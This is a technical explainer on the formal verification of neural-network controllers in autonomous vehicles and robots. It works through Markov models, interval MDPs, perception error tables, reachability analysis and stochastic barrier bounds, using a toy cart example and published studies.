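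A *Markov chain* gives every step a probability. It consists of a set of states S, an initial state s₀, and a function P, where P(s, s′) is the probability of going from s to s′ and the probabilities out of each state add up to 1. If a coin toss decides between pushes of −0.1 and +0.1, the cart goes from 1 to 0.4 or 0.6, and then to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, each with probability ¼. A Markov chain can express how likely a failure is, provided that the next step depends only on the present state. The state therefore has to include anything from the past that affects the next step.

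### Why an adversary makes the choices

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) combines chance with choice. Each state has one or more actions, and each action a has its own probabilities P(s, a, s′). In planning problems, the controller makes the choices and looks for the best ones. When an analyst checks a frozen controller, its rule fixes the commands, so the remaining choices represent whatever the analyst can't assign a probability to, such as a pilot's reaction or the cart's exact position within a cell.

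Suppose the track runs past a shed door. While the door is open, wind pushes the cart 0.1 to the left or right at each step, with probability ½ each. While it is shut, there is no wind. Nobody knows when the door will be open. If the cart starts at 1, how likely is it to be more than 0.33 to the right of the centre after two steps?

| Door at step 1 | Door at step 2 | Possible positions | Probability of more than 0.33 |
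|---|---|---|---|
| Shut | Shut | 0.25 | 0 |
| Shut | Open | 0.15, 0.35 | ½ |
| Open | Shut | 0.2, 0.3 | 0 |
| Open | Open | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | ¼ |

Each row resolves the choices in one way, turning the MDP into a Markov chain with a definite answer. (The second choice could also depend on the first gust, but here that never gives more than ¼.) The *worst case over all resolutions* is the highest of these answers, ½. It comes from calm followed by wind, so an analyst who tries only the obvious extremes, such as the most wind possible, can miss it.

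*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao et al., 2025) includes in its definition of an MDP an *adversary*, a rule that resolves the choices. The term does not imply that whatever moves the door is hostile. If the door opens at random, the true probability is an average of the rows above and cannot exceed ½. The same limit holds if the door is on a timer, or if someone opens it whenever the cart goes by. The limit can be pessimistic, since the worst resolution may be one that no real door would produce.

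### Probabilities known only within limits

An *interval MDP* replaces each probability with a range, [lower, upper], so it can represent random events whose odds the analyst knows only roughly. Peper and colleagues explain that the adversary now chooses both the actions and the probabilities within these ranges.

The chosen probabilities must still add up to 1, so they cannot all take their worst values. Suppose a detector locates an obstacle correctly with probability 0.90 to 0.98, reports it at the wrong distance with probability 0.01 to 0.08, and misses it with probability 0.01 to 0.05. The lower limits add up to 0.92, which leaves 0.08 to distribute. If a miss is the worst outcome, the adversary uses 0.04 of this to raise its probability to the limit of 0.05, and adds the other 0.04 to the wrong distance. The probabilities are then 0.90 for a correct location, 0.05 for a wrong distance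 and 0.05 for a miss. Programs called probabilistic model checkers, such as PRISM and Storm, can solve larger models of this kind by working backwards from the last step.

Suppose the detector has three frames in which to see an obstacle and misses it in each with probability between 0.01 and 0.05. After two misses, the chance of missing the last frame is at most 0.05. After one miss, the chance of missing both remaining frames is at most 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. From the start, the chance of missing all three is at most 0.05³ = 0.000125. The same steps give a lower bound of 0.01³ = 0.000001.

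This calculation assumes the misses are independent. But if glare or an odd shape caused the first miss, it is probably still there a fraction of a second later. Suppose a miss raises the probability of missing the next frame to between 0.3 and 0.6. The chance of three misses is then at least 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0009 and at most 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The upper bound is 144 times higher than it was under independence, although the range for the first frame has not changed.

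A test on separate, shuffled images cannot distinguish a detector that misses 5% of frames independently from one that misses 60% after a miss but only about 2% after a sighting, because both miss 5% overall. The difference appears only if the detector is tested on sequences and the model's state records whether the last frame was a miss. Without that record, the model treats the misses as independent, and the range of miss probabilities for each frame would have to extend to 0.26 for the upper bound to reach 0.018.

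Whether a range includes 0 also matters. If the probability of leaving a state is between 0.001 and 0.1 at every step, the system will eventually leave it with probability 1. But if the range starts at 0, the adversary can choose 0 every time and keep the system there forever. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that when ranges include 0, checking long-run properties becomes a kind of game and requires a special class of automata.

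### The exact network in the model

A learned controller can enter a model as the exact function that it computes. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, combine a ReLU network with surroundings that have several possible next states and no probabilities. They translate each unit y = ReLU(z), where z lies between known limits low and high, into linear inequalities with a switch δ that is either 0 or 1:

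y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ high · δ, y ≤ z − low · (1 − δ).

These inequalities force y = z when δ = 1 and y = 0 when δ = 0. The network and its surroundings over k steps become one large set of such inequalities, a *mixed-integer linear program*. A solver then looks for a starting state and a series of choices that lead to an unsafe state. If there are none, the system is safe for k steps.

The limit of k steps is necessary because, as Akintunde and colleagues proved, no algorithm can decide for every system of this kind whether all its runs will eventually reach a given condition, even if each state has only one successor. Their proof stores the tape of a Turing machine, an idealised computer, in the digits of two real numbers, so deciding whether the system reaches the condition would mean deciding whether any given program halts.

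Their test case was a variant of VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system that advises a pilot every second whether to climb or descend. Nine networks produce the advice, one for each possible previous advisory. In the model, the pilot chooses one of three accelerations each second, which gives up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of choices over ten seconds. In the group's experiments, one aircraft descended towards another below it. At a descent rate of 19.5 feet per second, the vertical separation always stayed above 100 feet. At 22.5 feet per second, the program found a run in which it fell to 97.7 feet after three seconds. In that run, the networks advised a climb each time and the pilot responded with the gentlest acceleration.

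A model that uses the exact network needs no error table, but it still rests on assumptions about the surroundings. A real pilot can choose any acceleration within a range, while the model includes only three values from it. A value in between might lead the networks to give different advice, and a proof for the three values does not cover that case.

The group also tested a network trained to cross a small grid of slippery ice, where each move may carry it sideways. The network always avoided the holes, but the group could not guarantee that it would reach the goal within ten steps, because a model without probabilities allows the ice to slip the wrong way every time. A Markov chain could have given the chance of reaching the goal.

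### A bounded error

An analyst who can't handle the exact network can replace it with a simple nominal function and an error of limited size. For the cart this gives

u = −0.5x + d, with d anywhere between −D and D.

If the cart is within 2 of the centre, its next position is at most 0.5 × 2 + D + 0.1 = 1.1 + D from the centre. The cart therefore stays safe as long as D is no more than 0.9, whatever else the network does. Peper and colleagues describe *perception contracts*, which apply this idea to vision. An analyst works out how accurate the position estimates must be for the closed-loop proof to succeed, then requires the vision system to be that accurate.

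The weak point is the evidence for D. The error was zero in all 21 tests of the faulty cart, but it is about 1.87 in the spike. A strict bound may also be useless for a network that reads camera images, even if someone can find one, because a single absurd reading makes D enormous. A table of error probabilities can give such readings a low probability instead.

### A table of measured errors

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, studied an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. The team left the camera and the network out of the model and put a table of error frequencies in their place, measured on 11,108 images. These are the counts for the heading:

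| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

A similar table covers five positions across the taxiway. Combining the tables with simple rules for the controller and the aircraft's motion gives a Markov chain. The aircraft fails if it leaves the taxiway (more than 8 metres from the centre line) or turns more than 35 degrees from that line.

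The published probabilities are enough to calculate the first two decisions by hand. An aircraft that is on the line and heading straight continues straight with probability 0.61, wrongly turns left with probability 0.12, and wrongly turns right with probability 0.27. After a wrong turn to the right, it turns right again with probability 0.037, which in this model takes it past 35 degrees. The chance of both right turns is 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%, and the corresponding path to the left adds almost nothing. PRISM can follow the chain for 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second.

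The coarse grid strongly affects this figure. The model has only three headings within the limit, so two turns in the same direction take the aircraft from straight ahead to failure. Whether a real aircraft turns so sharply between two decisions depends on its speed and the time between images, neither of which is in the model. Planned follow-up work would use finer divisions and check the models with hardware simulations. Until then, the probabilities are better suited to comparing designs than to predicting how often an aircraft will fail.

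They made one such comparison with a run-time check that rejects images on which the network's internal values suggest an error. The check passed 82.1% of the images, and on those the share of correct headings rose from 70% to 76%. In the model, the probability of failure fell, and the probability of giving up after ten rejected images in a row was very small. The team took this small probability as a sign that the mechanism works well. However, the model treats rejections as independent, so the probability of ten in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. If low sun causes one rejection, it will probably cause the next nine too, as in the example with three frames.

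Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the images are independent samples of the conditions the aircraft will meet, and that these conditions do not change. They also treat position and heading errors as independent of each other, though they note that a joint table would be more precise. To account for the limited data, they calculated confidence intervals for the failure probabilities, but the software completed no more than four steps in two hours.

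These intervals leave out errors that never occurred in the data, such as reading "left" as "right". If the true rate of that error were 1 in 1,000, there would still be a 12% chance of not seeing it in 2,101 images. Replacing zero with 1 in 1,000 in the model makes a second wrong turn to the left more than ten times as likely.

### Designing a controller around the table

Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, use error tables to design the controller as well. Their method, DeepDECS, starts from a Markov chain in which perception is perfect. It then adds the network's prediction and the results of run-time checks on that prediction to each state, and takes the probabilities from a test set. A search program then looks for controllers that meet the safety requirement and offer the best compromises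 between competing aims.

In one application, a mobile robot decides at each waypoint whether to go on or wait for another moving object to pass. It must complete its journey without a collision with probability at least 0.9, and should also be quick. When the robot was not on a collision course, the network correctly predicted this in 95% of the cases where its confidence was high, but in only 50% of the others. A controller that receives the confidence level with each prediction can make the robot wait when confidence is low.

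Calinescu and colleagues compared their controllers with others designed as if the network were always right. Only two of those designs appeared to meet the requirement, and their actual performance differed from what the designers would have expected. In another application, which alerts inattentive drivers in partly automated cars, no such design appeared to meet the limits on risk and nuisance. DeepDECS found controllers that met the requirements in both applications. Each additional run-time check improved the trade-offs, but by less than the one before.

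The evidence for the tables is weaker than the evidence for the method. The robot's data came from a simulator that the team wrote, with the other object starting at random positions and speeds, and the driver data came from a study in a driving simulator. The tables therefore represent those simulators, and the team warns that a change of conditions, such as snow for a system trained in summer, would invalidate the guarantee. The account of the robot's table is also inconsistent. The team gives the size of the test set as 49,000 samples in one place and a fifth of 20,000 in another, and the worked example divides the counts differently from the formula, so probabilities that should add up to 1 add up to 2.

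DeepDECS also treats the measured frequencies as exact. Calinescu and colleagues call the network's uncertainty irreducible because the network no longer learns. That is reasonable for the error on the next image, but the long-run error rate is a fixed number that we could estimate more precisely with more data, so the table also contains epistemic uncertainty.

### Ranges measured from data

Peper and colleagues therefore turn the table into an interval MDP, with a range for each error probability that reflects the amount of data. They can then guarantee, with a stated confidence in the data, that the probability of a safe run is at least a stated value. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) extends the idea to models in which the controller never observes the true state. Its guarantee holds if the true error rates lie within the ranges.

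In one example, Peper and colleagues model a simulated car that has to gain momentum to climb out of a valley and reads its position from images. They divide position and velocity into 1,073 cells and the reading error into 11 ranges. To find the possible next cells, their published procedure calculates the car's motion only at the corners of each cell. This is sufficient if the extremes always lie at the corners, but that is not guaranteed with a learned controller. The faulty cart's controller would give normal commands at both corners, 0.5 and 1, so the model would omit the step to the unsafe state.

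Their method also tests whether a model built in one environment still fits another. It collects new data and calculates, for each cell, the probability that the new error rates lie within the old ranges. In the team's experiments, this reliably distinguished familiar conditions from changed ones. They take the median probability over all cells, because cells with little data would otherwise pull the result down. But the median can be high even when the ranges are wrong in almost half the cells, possibly including those next to the unsafe states. The theorem that extends the guarantee to the new environment applies to the most cautious version of the method, which uses the lowest probability instead of the median.

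## Can every possible behaviour be enclosed by calculation?

Even the small model of the cart permits infinitely many trajectories, so no finite number of test runs can cover them all. *Reachability analysis* covers them by calculating with whole sets of states. The *reachable set* at a given time contains every state the closed loop can be in at that time, over all permitted starts and disturbances. If no reachable set up to some time limit contains an unsafe state, the modelled system is safe until then. The exact sets are usually too hard to compute for a trained controller, so tools compute over-approximations, which are larger sets that contain the exact ones. Most of the work goes into keeping these small.

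### Moving a set forward

The calculation repeats the same steps for every moment of the run:

1. Take a set that contains all possible present states (at first, the permitted starts).
2. Bound the commands that the network can issue anywhere in this set.
3. Put the states and commands through the plant equation.
4. Add every permitted disturbance.
5. Check whether the result touches an unsafe state, then use it as the set for the next step.

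Suppose the cart starts anywhere within ±1. The rule x_next = 0.5x + w halves this range, and the gusts add 0.1 at each end, so the cart is within ±0.6 after one step and ±0.4 after two. The next sets are ±0.3 and ±0.25, and they keep shrinking towards ±0.2. These sets are exact, because the cart can reach every position in them, and they stay far from the limit of 2.

A method is *sound* if the set it computes always contains the true reachable set. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, prove by induction that their method is sound. The first set contains every permitted starting state. If the set at one step contains every state the loop can be in, and no operation loses any reachable state, then the next set contains every state the loop can be in at the next step. Approximation can add states that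 never occur, but if the computed sets avoid the unsafe states, the true reachable sets avoid them too.

If a computed set touches an unsafe state, this does not prove that the system is unsafe, because the calculation may have added that state. Xie and Alanwar's program therefore returns either "proven" or "unknown", and they point out that "unknown" does not indicate whether the system is safe.

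### A false alarm about the cart

The simplest sound method, interval arithmetic, keeps only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. If x lies within ±1, the command u = −0.5x lies within ±0.5. The next position is x + u + w, so its range is ±(1 + 0.5 + 0.1) = ±1.6. The second step gives ±(1.6 + 0.8 + 0.1) = ±2.5, which is past the limit. The method therefore raises an alarm, even though the cart can be at most 0.4 from the centre by then.

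The error comes from treating x and u as independent. The highest sum combines x = 1 with u = +0.5, but the controller outputs +0.5 only at x = −1. Interval arithmetic therefore includes cases where the controller pushes the cart outwards, although it always pulls the cart back.

Cutting the starting set into twenty pieces, each 0.1 wide, tightens the bound on the position after the first step from ±1.6 to ±0.65. In the piece between 0.9 and 1, the command lies between −0.5 and −0.45, so the next position is at most 1 − 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.65. But a plant with six state variables, each cut into twenty, needs 64 million pieces. Keeping track of how u depends on x is usually better.

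### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method from research on neural networks, encloses the output between two linear functions of the input instead of two numbers. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how its successor α,β-CROWN applies to control. A ReLU unit needs approximating only if its input z can be either negative or positive. If z lies between low (below zero) and high (above zero), then

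α · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ high · (z − low) / (high − low), for any α from 0 to 1.

For the cart's two units at the first step, the upper line is 0.5z + 0.5. Substituting these bounds into u = −0.5 · ReLU(x) + 0.5 · ReLU(−x) gives

u ≤ −(0.5α + 0.25)x + 0.25.

This bound still contains x, so part of it cancels when we add the present position and the largest gust:

x_next ≤ (0.75 − 0.5α)x + 0.35.

At x = 1, the worst case, this is 1.1 − 0.5α. The lower bound mirrors it.

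| Method | After step 1 | After step 2 | Later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | ±1.6 | ±2.5 | Grows ever faster |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | ±1.1 | ±1.2 | Grows by 0.1 a step, passing 2 at step 11 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0.5 | ±0.85 | ±0.74 | Approaches ±0.4 |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | ±0.6 | ±0.4 | Approaches ±0.2, the exact answer |

Every row is sound, but two end in a false alarm. In the tool's name, α stands for an automatic search for good slopes and β for a refinement that splits units into separate cases.

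According to Li and colleagues, the program works through the network from output to input, which takes about as much computation as one gradient calculation in training. It can therefore process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a GPU. When the bounds on a box are inconclusive, the program cuts the box in two and tries again on each half, which is called *branch and bound*. A single cut at zero is enough for the cart, because each unit is linear on either side of zero.

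Branch and bound also catches the fault that 21 passing tests missed, the command of +1.5 between 0.731 and 0.732, because any sound enclosure must include that command. Pieces without the fault pass at once, and eleven halvings reduce a range of width 2 to a piece about as narrow as the fault. Unlike a grid of tests, the method doesn't require anyone to choose in advance how finely to divide the range.

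α,β-CROWN also searches for inputs that violate the property, both before it computes any bounds and again inside the pieces. If it finds one, the answer changes from "unknown" to "falsified". If the time limit runs out first, the answer stays "unknown". A violation found in a later step's enclosure needs checking, however, because the state may be one that the system never reaches. The engineer has to trace it back to a permitted start.

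### Zonotopes, star sets and polynomials

A *zonotope* describes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. If the cart starts at x = a, the command is −0.5a, and they add up to 0.5a because both depend on the same a. The gust adds a new unknown at each step, so the first position is 0.5a + 0.1b and the second is 0.25a + 0.05b + 0.1c. This gives exact ranges of ±0.6 and ±0.4.

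This calculation uses the formula u = −0.5x. If the analyst passes the zonotope through the two ReLU units instead, the usual approximation encloses each unit between parallel lines and gives ±0.85, the same result as linear bounds with α = 0.5. Each gust and each approximated unit also adds an unknown. Tools have to merge these unknowns occasionally, which enlarges the set slightly each time.

A *star set* adds linear inequalities on the unknowns, so it can be cut exactly where a ReLU unit switches on. The cart's starts become two stars, one with a ≥ 0 and one with a ≤ 0, and the result is ±0.6 again. Each further unit that might switch can double the number of stars, so tools also offer an approximate version that keeps a single star but fits less tightly.

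*Taylor models* suit plants with nonlinear equations and networks with smooth activation functions. They replace each function with a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the error. Xie and Alanwar report that every tool entered in the past five years in the nonlinear category of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verification software, relied on Taylor expansions. They also note that a Taylor polynomial is most accurate near one point and can fail completely far from it, even if the function is smooth. At x = 2, for example, 1/(1 + x²) is 0.2, but the first four partial sums of its Taylor series around 0, 1 − x² + x⁴ − x⁶ + …, are 1, −3, 13 and −51.

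The sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in neural networks, has the same problem. Its values lie between 0 and 1, but on inputs from −4 to 4, Xie and Alanwar's degree-8 Taylor polynomial is wrong by up to 2.1 and their degree-32 polynomial by up to 700. A Chebyshev polynomial, which fits the whole interval at once, is wrong by up to 0.0018 at degree 8 and by less than a billionth at degree 32.

They compared Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials in an otherwise identical program. On two oscillating systems, the Taylor enclosures blew up at steps 17 and 21 of 100, while the Chebyshev enclosures lasted all 100 steps and proved the specification. This overstates the advantage, because they had chosen starting sets that were too wide for the Taylor method but not for the Chebyshev method. On the pendulum and the two oscillators, Chebyshev polynomials could certify starting sets 7% to 22% wider than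 Taylor polynomials could. The gain was 67% with one sharply curved neural controller and zero with a ReLU controller. Plain interval arithmetic left all six of their safety cases "unknown", while the Chebyshev version proved five of them safe.

### Working backwards

An analyst can also work backward from the unsafe states to find which earlier states lead to them. Disturbances make this question ambiguous. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) separates states that *may* reach a target, under at least one permitted disturbance, from states that *must* reach it under all of them.

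On the faulty cart the two sets differ greatly. One step before failure they agree, because every position between 0.731 and 0.732 leads past 2 in any wind. Two steps before failure, the cart has to land in that interval, so 0.5x + w must lie between 0.731 and 0.732. Some gust can move the cart there from any position between 1.262 and 1.664, so it may fail from all of these positions. It is not certain to fail from any of them, since a slightly different gust misses the interval. Going back another step adds nothing, because the cart would have to start beyond 2.324, which is already unsafe. Within the track's limits, the dangerous starting positions are therefore the fault itself, from 0.731 to 0.732, and the range from 1.262 to 1.664. Tests that start between −1 and 1 cannot reveal the second range.

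A safety proof needs a set that contains every state that may fail, so the set can be too large but not too small. A proof that the system reaches a goal needs a set that contains only states certain to succeed, so it must not be too large. If the sound cart has to be within 0.3 of the centre after one step, starts up to 0.8 away may succeed, but only those up to 0.4 away are certain to, so the proof can include only those.

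Neural networks are hard to invert because many inputs can produce the same command. Akinwande and colleagues use mixed-integer programs, like those in the collision avoidance study by Akintunde and colleagues, to find the lowest and highest value of each state variable from which the system can enter the target in one step. The first search has to cover the whole operating domain, which makes the bounds loose, so they repeat the search inside the box those bounds form. For the guaranteed set, they propose a box and use forward analysis to check that every state in it lands in the target.

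In a model of an aircraft's attitude with six state variables, the team looked five steps back from an unsafe region of volume 0.0004. An earlier method, HyBReach-MILP, returned a box of volume 373,000, or about 63% of the operating domain, partly because it kept running out of time. Repeating the search reduced the volume to 125.

The full strategy, FABRIC, calculates forward from the starting states to find which states the system may reach during at least the first three quarters of the run. For the rest of the run, it calculates backward from the unsafe states to find which states may lead to them. The system is safe if the forward sets contain no unsafe states and the last forward set contains no state that may still lead to one.

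### Wrong readings and the worst case

*Hamilton-Jacobi analysis* also works backwards, but it assigns a value to every state. If the margin of the cart at position x is 2 − |x|, the value of a starting state is the smallest margin on the worst trajectory from there. A value of zero or less means the worst disturbances can cause a failure within the time limit. A program usually finds these values by solving an equation on a grid of states, going back in time from the end of the run.

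*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) extends this to controllers that misread the state. It replaces the camera and its network with the true state plus an error of limited size, and assumes that the error takes its worst value at every moment. On the cart, an error of at most E in the reading changes the command by at most 0.5E. The cart tolerates command errors of up to 0.9, so E can be as large as 1.8.

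In one case, Lin and colleagues studied an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second, which must stay within 10 metres of the centre line for 20 seconds. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a short formula turns the estimates into steering. They used test images to set limits on the network's errors. An aircraft starting on the centre line was provably safe with limits that covered 99.68% of the observed errors.

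The proof does not cover the remaining 0.32%. If the camera took one image per second and the errors were independent, about 6% of such runs would contain at least one error larger than the proof permits. Most of those runs would probably still end well, since the proof allows for the worst permitted error at every moment, but this is not guaranteed. Compared with the error table that Păsăreanu and colleagues built for another taxiing system, this method avoids the coarse division into a few headings but provides no estimate of how likely failure is.

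Their other case, a lunar rover driving in the dark, shows why random trials are a poor way to find a worst case. The error in the rover's position grows until the rover switches on its lights. The team simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each point of the grid, but these runs missed many starting points from which Hamilton-Jacobi analysis found a collision. Random errors tend to cancel out, whereas a collision may need errors that keep misleading the controller in the same direction.

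Grids limit the method to plants with few variables. With about 100 points per variable, three variables need a million points and twelve would need 10²⁴. A grid solution is also a numerical approximation that improves as the grid gets finer, so its guarantee is less strict than that of an enclosure that accounts for every error.

### What current tools can verify

Akinwande and colleagues trained controllers of different sizes for three plants from the ARCH-COMP benchmarks. They timed forward analysis alone on a desktop processor, and then FABRIC, which needs separate runs for safety and for reaching the goal. The table adds the times of those two runs.

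| Plant | State variables | Controller | Horizon | Computing time | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 3 hidden layers of 50 to 200 units | 20 steps (2 s) | 2 to 3 s forward, 17 to 26 s FABRIC | Akinwande and colleagues |
| Simple car | 4 | 1 hidden layer of 250 to 1,000 units | 50 steps (10 s) | 19 to 49 min forward, 9 to 13 min FABRIC | Akinwande and colleagues |
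| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 3 hidden layers of 32 to 128 units | 10 steps (1 s) | 97 to 120 min forward, 3 to 4 h FABRIC | Akinwande and colleagues |
| Taxiing aircraft | 3 | Formula with two constants | 20 s | At most 2 s on a GPU | Lin and colleagues |
| Rover | 3 | 2 hidden layers of 128 units | 2.5 s | 27 s on a GPU | Lin and colleagues |

FABRIC was useful for the car. For the aircraft's attitude, it was faster only on the safety question, which took about an hour. Analysing one second of flight with six state variables therefore takes at least an hour of computing.

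These proofs also cover only a small range of starting states and little or no disturbance. The car starts in a square 0.05 wide, with its angle and speed fixed to within 0.01. Covering a square 1 wide would take 400 such runs, or more than two days at the fastest rate in the table, and would still cover only one angle and speed. The disturbance in the car model is at most 0.0001, and the attitude model has none. The published description of the car also limits the speed to between −1 and 1 but starts the car at 1.5. This is probably a misprint, but it would matter if the program used the same numbers, because the backward search looks for dangerous states only inside the stated domain.

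*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) puts the practical limit for set-based proofs at a few hundred neurons. The car's controller has 1,000 units in a single layer, which suggests that the limit also depends on the network's depth and on the plant. The diffusion models and vision-language models that now plan robots' movements contain millions of neurons, far too many for these methods.

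Nath and colleagues avoid the problem by verifying a smaller system, in which a network of at most 100 neurons steers the robot along a path that the large model proposed in advance. With the path fixed, they write the whole run as one formula whose inputs are the starting state and all the disturbances. They then bound the formula's output using the software library on which α,β-CROWN is built. They applied this method to a simulated quadcopter with twelve state variables.

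The proof shows that the small controller can follow one particular path safely, from starts in a small box and with disturbances of known size. It does not show that the large model plans safely. Paths that pass go into a library for later use. Each proof takes the safe region as given, so it does not cover an obstacle that appears after the calculation.

### Why enclosures grow

Errors in a set calculation compound. If the set at one step is too large, the program has to bound the network's output over too wide a range at the next step, which makes those bounds looser too.

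The shape used to store a set can make the computed set grow even when every formula is exact. Suppose a plant rotates its state by 45° at each step, and the tool stores every set as a box with sides parallel to the axes. A square rotated by 45° needs a box √2 times as wide. After eight steps the real square is back where it began, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. Specialists call this the *wrapping effect*.

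Lin and colleagues measured the growth on the rover by comparing their method with NNV 2.0, a widely used tool based on star sets and zonotopes. NNV's set of dangerous states was 1.9 times as large as theirs for a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times for 2.5 seconds. Following its documentation, they ran NNV with a fresh box at every step, which makes wrapping worse. Other settings might have narrowed the gap.

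Tools can reduce the growth by bounding several steps in one calculation, as Nath and colleagues do for the whole flight. This removes the intermediate boxes but makes the calculation larger and slower.

Another way is to prove something about a single step that holds for ever. On the cart, every start within ±1 leads to a position within ±0.6, which is again within ±1, so the argument repeats without end. For plants with several variables, Li and colleagues use a function V that measures distance from the desired state and give the verifier a condition of the form

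V(x_next) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x) + ψ(w), with ψ(w) at most ν.

The system can never leave a region where V is at most ρ if this condition holds throughout the region, ρ is at least ν/κ, and one step never leaves the box being checked. For the cart, V(x) = |x| and ψ(w) = |w| satisfy the condition with κ = 0.5 and ν = 0.1. Any region of ±0.2 or wider therefore traps the cart, including the whole safe part of the track. Finding V for a complicated plant is the hard part. Researchers often train a second network to serve as V and then verify both networks together.

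### What the calculation takes for granted

No simple equation relates an aircraft's position to the image its camera will record. Lin and colleagues leave modelling images to future work and use a bounded error instead. The enclosure is then a proof about the controller and the plant, but the bound on the camera's error still comes from measurements on test images.

Unbounded noise causes a similar difficulty. If the gusts on the cart follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, any gust is possible, so the reachable set is the whole line and no calculation can prove absolute safety. An analyst can cut the distribution off at three standard deviations, but a gust exceeds that in 0.27% of steps, so about 93% of thousand-step runs would include a gust that the proof doesn't cover. A wider cut-off covers more runs, if the system can tolerate the larger gusts. This cart withstands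 gusts of up to 1, or twenty standard deviations, from anywhere on the safe part of the track. Systems with a smaller margin need a limit on the probability of failure instead.

Every enclosure also depends on the plant equation. Suppose the cart's commands take effect one step later than the model assumes, so the real cart follows x_next = x − 0.5 · x_previous + w. The proof that it settles within 0.2 of the centre is then false, because a bad series of gusts can push it to about 0.33. Checking the proof again would not reveal the mistake, since every line is correct for the cart in the model. Xie and Alanwar state that their certificates apply only to the step-by-step formula that a simulator executes. Extending them to a machine that moves continuously requires a bound on the difference between the formula and the machine, and another on what happens between steps.

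## How can a model limit the probability of failure?

Since normally distributed gusts can be any size, set enclosure cannot prove that the cart never fails. An analyst can instead calculate an upper limit on the probability that it reaches an unsafe state within a given number of steps.

Cutting off the distribution limits the probability of failure, but the limit is loose if the safety margin is small. Suppose the gusts have mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The cart can withstand gusts of up to 1 at every step, and the chance that at least one of ten gusts exceeds 1 is about 1.5 × 10⁻²². If the track were unsafe beyond 0.6, however, a cart starting at the centre could withstand gusts of only up to 0.3 at every step, and the chance of a larger one in ten steps is 2.7%. The true risk of failure is below 2 in a million, because a single gust of 0.35 is harmless unless others push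 the same way, and cutting off the distribution ignores how likely that is.

### The barrier bound

A *stochastic barrier function* B gives every state a number that measures danger. It has to meet four conditions:

1. B is never negative.
2. B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
3. B is at most g in every permitted starting state.
4. From any safe state, B rises by at most c per step on average.

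The probability of failure within T steps is then at most g + cT. Mathiesen (2026), in *Safety verification of discrete-time stochastic systems*, traces the theory to the 1960s, though its use in formal verification is recent.

The proof adds an allowance for the steps still to come. Let M = B(x) + c × (steps remaining). At each step, B rises by at most c on average and the allowance falls by exactly c, so M doesn't rise on average, whatever happened before. This makes M a *supermartingale*. The proof stops each run at its first failure, or after T steps if it doesn't fail. The average of M when the runs stop is at most its starting value, g + cT. M is at least 1 in failed runs and at least 0 in the others, so its average is at least the proportion of runs that fail. That proportion is therefore at most g + cT.

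This is *Ville's inequality*, which comes from the mathematics of betting. A gambler who plays a fair game and cannot go into debt has at most a one in ten chance of ever holding ten times the initial stake.

Take the cart with x_next = 0.5x + w, a start within 0.5 of the centre, and B = x²/4. At x = 2, where the unsafe region begins, B is 1. At the start it is at most 0.25/4, so g = 0.0625. The average of x_next² is 0.25x² + 0.01, because the gusts have mean zero and variance 0.01. The average rise is therefore

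(0.25x² + 0.01)/4 − x²/4 = 0.0025 − 0.1875x²,

which is largest at the centre, so c = 0.0025. Over ten steps the probability of failure is at most 0.0625 + 10 × 0.0025 = 8.75%.

### Why this limit is loose

The true probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁶³. A cart that starts at 0.5 is most likely to fail at the second step, and even then it would have to land almost 17 standard deviations from its average position.

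Most of the 8.75% bound comes from g. An average B of 0.0625 could mean that 6.25% of the carts have reached the limit while the others stand at the centre, or that all of them stand safely at 0.5. The bound from Ville's inequality has to cover the first case. The remainder of the 8.75% comes from adding c at every step. B falls on average when the cart is away from the centre, so its average soon levels off at about 0.0033, but the bound keeps growing and reaches 100% after 375 steps.

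A better B stays close to zero until the danger is real. With B = x⁴/16, g falls to 0.0039 and c to 0.0000225, which gives a limit of 0.41%. An exponential does far better:

B = e^(25(x² − 4)).

For normal gusts, the average of B after one step is √2 · e^(12.5x² − 100). B again rises most at the centre, where c = 0.41 · e⁻¹⁰⁰, and g is e^(−93.75). The limit on the probability of failure over ten steps is about 2 × 10⁻⁴¹. On the narrower track, the same function with 0.36 in place of 4 gives a limit of 0.06% for a start at the centre, compared with 2.7% from cutting off the gusts.

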